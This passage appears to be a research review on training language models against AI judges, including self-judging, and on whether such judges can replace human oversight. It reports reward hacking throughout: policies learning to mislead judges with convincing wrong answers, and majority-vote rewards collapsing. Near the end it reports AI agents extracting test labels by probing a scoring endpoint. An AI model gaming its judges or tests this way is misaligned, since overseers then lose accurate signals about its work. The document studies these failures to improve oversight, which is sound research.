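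$$\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}} = \Pr_{(y, y') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\text{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $r^*$ is the true quality. The result depends on $\mathcal{D}$. Benchmarks measure accuracy on a stock of existing answers, while training applies the reward model only to answers from the current policy, so a good benchmark score can mislead.

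Suppose a policy answers correctly 20% of the time. Another 78% of its answers contain ordinary mistakes, and the last 2% contain a rare mistake that the judge always misses. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary mistakes, so on a sample of these answers it gives the right verdict 89% of the time. The policy then trains repeatedly on its accepted answers, each time reproducing the mix it trained on:

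| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Rare mistake | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 29% |
| 3 | 89% | under 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 45 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 6% | 0% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Training against the judge greatly improves the policy for three rounds. After that, the policy shifts toward a rare mistake that the judge slightly prefers to a correct answer, even though the judge's accuracy on each kind of answer never falls. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

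*RewardBench 2* (2025), an updated benchmark for reward models, similarly warns that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, because the result also depends on the training setup. Scores are, however, a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several sampled answers.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found large differences between judges with similar test scores. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the source of truth and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some by reasoning first and others by scoring directly. They then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy whose judge didn't reason ended with high scores from that judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, although this took longer with larger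 judges.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test did not predict how gpt-oss-120b would rate policies trained against that judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had written criteria but didn't reason scored 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.893. Yet only the reasoning judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The high ratings were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a policy trained against a smaller reasoning judge and found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of doing the task. Its outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's creative writing about 90% of the time. These judges had learned from a stronger model's labels, an advantage that a self-taught judge lacks.

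### A hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when the judge is the policy's own base model. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. It has to return a final answer and a trace of its working, with its reasoning mode switched off.
2. The same model judges each answer without a reference, and accepts it if its score for correctness is at least 0.5 out of 1.
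3. Training makes accepted answers more probable than rejected answers to the same question.
4. The loop runs for two iterations. Zhou compares the policy's answers to 1,319 test questions with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge ever sees.

Training raised the share of the policy's answers that the judge passed from 0.716 to 0.938, but the share that were correct stayed at about one in five (0.209 before, 0.202 after).

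The difference between the two shares is the judge-truth gap. Write EM (for "exact match") for the share of answers that are correct, FPR for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR for the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then

$$p = \text{EM}(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \text{EM})\,\text{FPR}$$

and subtracting EM gives the gap:

$$p - \text{EM} = (1 - \text{EM})\,\text{FPR} - \text{EM} \cdot \text{FNR}$$

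Before training, EM was 0.209. The judge accepted 0.964 of the correct answers (an FNR of 0.036) and 0.651 of the wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, and the gap between the pass rate and EM was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507.

More than two thirds of the final gap of 0.735 existed before any training. The judge was poor from the start, and training removed most of the little value it had. At first, 28% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 21% of all answers. In one run that Zhou reports in detail, the judge ended up accepting 96.5% of the correct answers and 90.6% of the wrong ones. Filtering by its verdicts would then have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the generation-verification gap had almost closed even though the policy had not improved.

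The judge-truth gap can't exceed 1 − EM, because FPR can't exceed 1. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it is mostly arithmetic, and only the assumption that training leaves accuracy unchanged could fail. How close the gap comes to the bound is more informative. With reasoning off, it reached 0.735 of a possible 0.791. With reasoning on, the policy started at 84% accuracy on a related set of maths problems, and the gap reached only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers there, but the policy gave few of them.

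Two controls support Zhou's explanation that the policy learned to write more convincing errors. On a subset of 128 questions, an unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so drift in the judge's standards can't explain the rise. The other control used the answer key instead of the judge to reward the policy. The judge's pass rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. The newly accepted errors were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

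When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. It was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B because that model, as a judge, initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### Errors that convince other judges

A natural defence is to have a different model judge the answers. Zhou had several judges mark the same set of answers, some from before training and some from after. The last column shows how much more often each judge accepted correct answers than wrong ones.

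| Judge | Share of wrong answers accepted | Advantage of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 0.651 to 0.906 | 0.313 to 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 to 0.833 | 0.360 to 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 to 0.766 | 0.377 to 0.165 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 to 0.918 | 0.207 to 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 to 0.568 | 0.270 to 0.082 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 to 0.552 | 0.311 to 0.086 |

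Every judge became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, including the judges that had not been used in training. The effect on those judges was uneven. The share of wrong answers that Llama accepted rose by only 9 points, and about half of its decline came from rejecting more correct answers.

The unanimous panel in the last row did little better than its strictest member. (The table shows the run where it did best, and the average over three runs was 0.651 after training.) Zhou explains this by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, then

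$$\text{FPR}_{\text{all}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\prod_i q_i(s)\right] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\left[q_i(s)\right]$$

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and two judges each accept 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, 25% of wrong answers would get past both judges, but here 41% do. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, 81% will get past both. The judges' mistakes are similarly related in Zhou's data, where the panel accepted 581 wrong answers and independent judges would have accepted about 497. The argument assumes that judges respond only to plausibility, so it doesn't rule out a panel in which one member works out the answer.

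Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge that had played no part in training rose from 56% to 85%.

Even without training, selection can find errors that the judge misses. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judge them, and keep one that it accepted. Compared with picking a program at random, this raised the judge-truth gap from 0.20 to 0.588, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

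That small gain is surprising because, on a fixed set of programs, the judge had accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. If it could separate programs for the same problem that well, and each problem had both right and wrong candidates, the share passing should have risen to roughly 46%. The fixed set pooled programs for different problems, so part of the judge's apparent skill may have been recognising easy problems. All 16 programs may also have been wrong on many of the hard problems. In either case, the pooled acceptance rates overstated how much the judge could improve a policy.

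### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. With a stronger version that added an instruction to reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers on the 128-question subset.

The fix that worked was to make the judge write its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. When the judge could still see the policy's answer while writing its own, the false-positive rate on that subset fell from 0.719 to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted. Zhou also tried hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

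The method comes with a guarantee. When the policy's answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by producing the same wrong answer, and it can't do that more often than it gets the problem wrong. Therefore

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{solve-acc}$$

where solve-acc is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts it at 0.93, for a limit of 0.07. The measured rate was lower still because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem seldom coincide. On yes-or-no questions they always would, and the false-positive rate would equal the limit.

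The judge with the stronger prompt was at 0.719, far above the limit. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer had biased the judge's own solution (anchoring). But the judge may not have solved the problem at all. Its output format puts the score before the explanation, and an ordinary judgment in this study was limited to 256 tokens. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself had 2,048 tokens and could reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from doing the calculation, whether or not the judge can see the policy's answer.

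The repair also works as a training reward. In three runs that rewarded the policy for matching the judge's hidden solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed essentially flat.

### Judging only what the judge can solve

This protection makes the judge's reliability depend on its ability to solve the problem. Zhou's judge had an unusual advantage over the policy. The two had the same weights, but the policy answered without reasoning and was right 21% of the time, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems.

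A policy as capable as the judge would fail on much the same problems. Suppose both solve the same 60 questions out of 100 and fail on the other 40. The judge's overall accuracy is 60%, but its accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong is zero. The limit on its false positive rate is then 1, so it could accept every wrong answer. It will do so if a shared false belief leads both to the same wrong answers.

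The rule also makes the judge reject any correct answer it can't produce itself. If the policy learns to solve 10 of the 40 hard questions, the judge rejects all 10 answers, and training pushes the policy back toward the judge's mistakes. The original reason for optimism was that a judge may recognise a good answer it could never have found. Requiring the judge to commit to an answer first makes it harder to fool but removes that advantage.

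In Zhou's coding experiment, making a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which is a weak solver, write its own solution first raised its gap from 0.588 to 0.637. The same change lowered an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227. The smaller judge's result fits the finding in *No Free Labels* that a judge's own wrong answer is a bad reference. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet extend to essays or plans. Zhou suggests that a judge of those might commit to a list of criteria instead, but hasn't tested this.

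### Self-judged training that improved performance

Other experiments have trained policies successfully against judges of their own level. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), also known as RLSR, used Qwen 2.5 7B as both policy and judge. The judge stayed frozen and saw only the final answer, so the policy couldn't sway it with an explanation.

One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, (7 × 3) − 2 is a solution. The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. The policy learned to exploit three of them, and its true performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

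On integration problems, the model trained on variants it had generated itself. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose to 43% before levelling off. Simonds and colleagues call this an 8% improvement, so the base model scored 35% if they mean percentage points, or about 40% if they mean a relative gain. They suspect the frozen judge caused the plateau. On an easier set of integrals, the judge made both kinds of error about 10% of the time, but the policy still improved.

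In the most striking result, the judge was worse at the task than the policy. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam, and a version of Qwen trained on another model's reasoning scored 50%. With GPT-4o as its judge, the Qwen model rose to 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped to save money. The exam has only 20 questions, so these scores are imprecise, but a 17-point gain is large. A judge can check a proposed integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding the integral. If GPT-4o had been required to commit to its own answer first, it would have rejected many of the correct answers behind this improvement.

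Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, worked with open-ended questions, mainly about medicine and science. A frozen copy of the starting policy checks each answer against written criteria that come with the dataset. The method then estimates how much each token contributed to the judge's decision and divides the reward accordingly. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after training with different judges:

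| Test | Before training | Judge: frozen copy of itself | Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | Judge: Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

The model's own judgments were almost as useful as those of a model 20 times its size. The written criteria probably explain much of this. Like RecurSE's rubrics, they are an outside signal that leaves the judge less to work out.

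The answers may have improved less than their scores, which came from another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The HealthBench score also rose under a second grader, from Mistral, but by a smaller amount (from 28.1 to 36.4). Agreement between graders doesn't prove that the answers improved, because Liu and colleagues showed that policies can learn to fool strong graders they never trained against. Zhang and colleagues ran one transfer test with an answer key, GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The policy trained on open-ended science questions scored 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

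### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a separate judge. The model answered each maths question 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. They compared this with training on the correct answers by testing both versions on competition problems that neither had seen in training.

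At first, training with the majority reward and training with true labels gave almost the same results. The majority reward roughly doubled the model's accuracy, and on two of the three training sets it matched the best results from true labels. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, performance with the majority reward peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true labels kept improving performance. By step 1,200, in every example the researchers showed, the model trained with the majority reward ended its response with the answer 1, surrounded by random text.

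That behaviour earns the maximum reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. The majority label changes with the policy, so the policy can raise its reward by changing the label instead of solving the problem. RecurSE's shared-output shortcut worked similarly.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse within their training budget. They could fix the labels in advance using the base model's majority votes, which gave about the same peak performance. They could train on only the easiest third of DAPO, or stop early using a small set of questions with known answers. Choosing the easy questions by the size of the majority, which doesn't require correct labels, worked about as well as choosing them by the true success rate.

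*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with a range of rewards based on a model's votes or confidence. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and adjusting the training method made little difference. Training on very small datasets did not cause a collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer to every problem was wrong. On tasks where checking is easier than solving, models rewarded by their own checking improved steadily without collapsing, though He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

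### Why the results differ

| Training run | Starting point | Source of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, school maths without reasoning | 21% correct | Same model, marking the answers it is shown | Pass rate rose, accuracy flat |
| Simonds and colleagues, integration | 35–40% correct | Frozen copy that sees only final answers | Rose to 43%, then levelled off |
| Zhang and colleagues, medical questions | HealthBench score of 32.2 | Frozen copy with written criteria | Rose to 44.5, according to another model |
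| Shafayat and colleagues, hard maths | About half the later peak | Current majority vote | Rose, then collapsed |
| Shafayat and colleagues, same questions | About half the later peak | Base model's majority vote, fixed in advance | Rose and stayed stable |

Starting accuracy matters because a policy that is often wrong gives the judge more errors to accept. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the integration policy also began with more wrong answers than right ones and still improved. The room for real improvement may matter more. In Zhou's main experiment, the policy had to answer without its usual reasoning, and even training on the answer key raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so finding errors that the judge would accept was by far the easier way to gain reward. In Countdown, the policy could reason at length, and learning to solve the puzzles earned it a lot of reward.

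The tasks also differed in how easily the judge could check an answer. It could check a short arithmetic expression by evaluating it, or an integral by differentiating it, and both are routine calculations. Checking the final number in a school maths problem usually means solving the problem again. Zhou's judge was able to do this, but apparently didn't when it judged in the ordinary format.

A short run that ends with a better policy can't show that the policy wouldn't have learned to exploit the judge in a longer one. Zhou's policy learned to exploit its judge within two rounds of at most 96 steps each, but Shafayat and colleagues saw several hundred steps of real improvement before the collapse. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, some policies took 700 to 1,000 steps to learn to mislead gpt-oss-120b.

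Freezing the judge prevents the policy from changing the labels, which explains why fixed majority votes were stable, but it doesn't remove the judge's existing mistakes. Liu and colleagues froze all the judges in their experiments, and Zhou used a frozen Llama judge to train a Qwen policy, but the policies still exploited the judges. The solver trained against J-Zero's frozen judge only stopped improving, though a longer run might have ended differently.

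Even the successful experiments relied on correct answers from outside the loop. Simonds and colleagues needed a formal checker to find out which of their four prompts was safe. Shafayat and colleagues needed a few known answers to decide when to stop training, unless they fixed the labels or used only easy questions. In both cases, the policy's own reward kept rising as its answers got worse.

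## Whether such judges can replace human oversight

The few known answers in those experiments served a different purpose from the thousands of rewards the judges supplied. People who oversee training do at least three things. They label answers in bulk so that the model learns which ones to favour. They set the standard for those labels, such as what counts as helpful and how much risk is acceptable. They also audit the judge and the policy to find out when either has gone wrong. A self-taught judge could take over most of the labelling and still help little with the auditing.

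### Supplying labels in bulk

The case for replacing people is strongest here, because expert labels are slow and expensive, and cheaper ones are often wrong. In the experiment on guessing which blogger was male, Wen and colleagues found that the annotators' labels never contradicted each other, but only 53.8% of the labels for the 48 training examples were right.

Some comparisons are nearly impossible for people to judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran a small trial in which people compared pairs of long answers, many about code or maths. They concluded that having people annotate the full set was impractical, because the answers were too long for anyone to track small details and the topics required too many kinds of expertise.

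If self-training only elicits what the base model already knows, it can still replace much of the human labelling wherever that model can tell good answers from bad ones. The Claude-based reward model trained without human labels is the best example so far. Self-training falls short where correct labels are plentiful, because self-labelling didn't match training on a large set of them. If self-training can also add new knowledge, people could stop labelling in bulk even there, but somebody would still have to find out what the judge had learned.

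### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Human labels can be useful even when they are worse than the model's own judgments could be. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model standing in for the human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, and a much larger pretrained model trained on those labels.
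3. Another copy of the large model trained on correct labels, which gave the true-label ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0.

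GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a training term that increased GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were particularly poor on reward modelling, the task closest to judging, and no method worked consistently across tasks.

Burns and colleagues explain the gains as elicitation, meaning that the student already has most of the knowledge and the labels only need to indicate the task. They also give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder. Such a model may be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make copying them easier. Superhuman knowledge may also be harder to elicit than the abilities tested today, because today's models' pretraining data contained a great deal of human-level work.

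Elicitation may not explain all of the student's improvement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the student before training, 79.2% for the supervisor, 82.5% for the trained student and 86.3% for the ceiling model, giving a PGR of about 0.46. The trained student was right on 42.2% of the test items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That figure probably overstates the transfer, because Burns and colleagues' versions of these tasks have only two possible labels, so random differences between training runs would also produce some right answers on these items.

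Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. A judge that learns from its own verdicts is therefore at a disadvantage, because it shares all of its supervisor's weaknesses.

Work in 2026 has improved on these results, usually by using the weak supervisor's output more selectively. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor that uses the weak teacher's internal activity to estimate which of the teacher's labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes beat training on true labels. Each trained student could also serve as the next teacher, and the gains accumulated. But the predictor presumably has to learn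 from some labels whose correctness is known. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the supervisor has an easier task, because it only writes criticisms and the stronger model makes the final judgment. A criticism only has to point toward a useful revision, though the method still needs a filter to remove poor ones.

The highest PGR comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one, and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, found a direction in the student's internal activity that seemed to distinguish true from false, and gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with it. It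 then rewarded the student for confident verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best. The researchers say the test set had in effect become a validation set, so 0.97 is optimistic. On new datasets, the best method carried over to both maths and code, but another failed on code. The researchers also tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

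### Setting the standard

A judge needs some facts about people, such as the hidden preference for poems about the sun, that better reasoning can't supply. This limit applies whether self-training elicits abilities the base model already has or adds new ones, as long as the training loop includes no information about what the people concerned want.

A pretrained model knows a lot about common preferences, so people can state a standard briefly and leave the model to apply it. In earlier work on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues suggest combining their method with a constitution, a set of principles for the model. The model would label which of two answers follows the principles better, and a reward model would train on those labels. People would still write the constitution and check that the model interprets it as they meant it.

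Individual needs are harder to write down in advance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and had a model decide which ones should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model selected only 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent, and a judge would have needed to know what this user wanted to mark it down for containing cheese.

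Researchers have found several ways to get more use from limited human guidance. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts reusable criteria from people's written criticisms and applies them to a larger set of examples labelled only with the preferred answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a judge to learn from a copy of itself that is given a list of expert criteria, each marked with the answer it favours. The judge learns to evaluate without the list. Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on written criteria as still grounded in human judgment when medical records, conversations and expert standards determine what the evaluator learns to value.

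*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and trains a policy on criteria that the policy itself researches and writes. If the criteria draw on good outside documents, they may be better than what a hurried annotator would write. But training then changes the criteria as well as the answers, as it did when majority rewards collapsed. The criteria could drift away from what people want while the policy still scores well, so the scores wouldn't reveal the drift.

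### Mistakes that models share

If a judge accepts a false lemma, running it again can't reveal the error. Checking with a different model helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues measure this with a score that compares how often two models give the same answer, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

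$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the score is 0.42, where zero means they agree no more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

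In one study, nine judge models marked other models' answers to hard questions without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the same questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Choosing a judge from outside the policy's model family therefore reduces the bias only if the two also differ in their mistakes.

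Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also notes that some wrong answers are closer to right than others, and better models may converge on those. Both studies use multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so they are better evidence of the trend than of how similar current models are.

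If self-training only elicits knowledge the base model already has, the judge will keep the base model's errors. If it also adds new knowledge, that will correct some of those errors. In either case, an auditor can't identify the remaining errors by checking whether models agree, because other capable models probably share some of them.

### How many true labels a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how far an auditor can reduce the number of expert labels needed by combining them with many verdicts from an automated judge.

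The error in a judge's estimate of a new model's accuracy varies from model to model, so the judge can rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might be right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and two models might be right on those same 80. If one model also gets 5 of the other 20 right and the second gets 15, their true scores are 85 and 95. But they score 95 and 85 when graded against the judge's answers, because the better model disagrees with the judge more often.

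The auditor can correct the judge's estimate by checking a random sample of its verdicts. If the judge accepts 91% of all answers, and the sample shows that its marks run one point too high, the corrected estimate is 90%. With $n$ true labels and $N$ further verdicts, this is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where $s$ is the true mark and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's mark. Dorner and colleagues show that the best weighted average of this estimate and the plain average of the true labels is optimal among unbiased methods. Even with unlimited verdicts, it makes each true label worth at most

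$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge's marks match the truth no more often than the model's answers do (and at least half the time). The judge can therefore save at most half of the true labels.

Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, so at least half of the answers it rejects are correct. Its rejections therefore don't reliably show where the model went wrong.

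Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the auditor wants to know this to within two points with 95% confidence:

| Judge | True labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 864 |
| 90% accurate, accepts 95% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones | 712 |
| 90% accurate, accepts no wrong answers but rejects one right answer in nine | 480 |
| Limit for any judge no more accurate than the model | 432 |
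| Limit for a judge with a quarter as many mistakes as the model | 108 |

The last row uses an extension of the theorem, in which a judge that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of each label by at most $2/\varepsilon$.

The amount of human labelling a judge saves depends on how well its verdicts correlate with the true marks, not on how often they agree. If nine in ten answers are correct, a judge that accepts nine in ten at random will agree with the true marks 82% of the time but save no labelling. In tests with models from 2023 and 2024, judges saved less than half of the labelling unless a leading model was judging a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly.

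The theorem covers only estimating a model's average score from randomly chosen examples, without predicting which questions the judge gets wrong. It doesn't cover training, where a mediocre judge can still improve a policy. Dorner and colleagues also note that judges can save much more labelling when checking is considerably easier than answering, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. The limit also applies to crowdworkers, whose labels help just as little if the majority of the group is less accurate than the model.

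If self-training only elicits abilities the base model already has, the theorem's limit will apply once the policy is as accurate as the judge. A judge that kept acquiring new abilities could stay more accurate than the policy and save more labels, but the auditor would need true labels to know this.

Finding a particular kind of mistake can take far fewer labels than measuring an average. In the earlier example of a policy trained against a flawed judge, the mistake initially appeared in 2% of answers. An auditor who checks 150 answers has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After three rounds of training, the mistake appears in 10% of answers, and checking 29 gives about the same chance. So it makes sense to keep auditing fresh answers from the current policy, provided that the auditor can recognise the mistake.

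### What users notice

Developers can get such checks at very little cost from people who use a model's answers. To find out how useful these users' complaints are, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult technical questions. In one answer, they changed an instruction to delete inactive users' accounts so that it would have deleted everyone's. A model then tried to improve each answer, either alone or with feedback that explained how to fix the problem.

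Feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of fixing errors from 86% to 96%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 49% to 81%. With 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

The researchers then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better:

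| Model that revised the answer | Judge chose the fixed version, planted errors | Judge chose the fixed version, real feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

Ties count as failures here, so 34% doesn't mean that the judge usually chose the worse answer. The figures for real feedback are also uncertain, because another model labeled which answers were fixed. On real conversations, its labels matched those of human annotators only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The result for planted errors is more reliable, and 54.6% is low for a strong judge.

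The same judge chose the original answer over its corrupted copy more than 96% of the time when the planted error was the only real difference between them. Once both answers had been rewritten, they also differed in many ways in style and structure, which made the error harder to pick out. Judges trained on planted errors may struggle with ordinary pairs for the same reason.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether models judge worst where they can't improve an answer themselves. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions, only one of which fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed its own version without help, and 72.2% on questions where it had needed feedback. That fits what Krumdick and colleagues found for answers, though the second group of questions may have been harder for any judge.

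The researchers speculate that feedback contains information that isn't in the model's weights and that self-improvement therefore could never supply. Their results only partly support this. Telling the models only that a problem existed raised Qwen's success rate from 49% to 60% and Gemini's from 86% to 90%. In those extra cases, the model could evidently find and fix the error once it had a reason to look. More explicit feedback helped more, and for some real complaints, such as the one about the vegan recipe, only the user could have supplied the missing fact.

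### What developers' papers report

Developers have published more about experiments with model-generated rewards than about how they train the models they release. Models can label preference pairs for a reward model or score the policy's outputs directly, and Yang and colleagues list examples of both. According to Burns and colleagues, Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on a model's judgments based on written principles, began with training on human feedback.

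In 2025 Wen and colleagues wrote that post-training generally still relied on people to specify what models should do. Their Claude experiment shows that a developer could do without human preference labels in one part of training. It doesn't establish that Anthropic does so for its released models, or how much of the reward in any company's training comes from models.

Both Anthropic projects also depended on people checking the results. Wen and colleagues at first thought their unsupervised scores were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on other datasets, ran it again on a file with every label removed, and had a co-author reproduce the findings with separate code and a different Claude model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had tried to make their tests hard to cheat, but they had not predicted any of the tricks the agents found. After they patched the ones they discovered, the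 agents found others.
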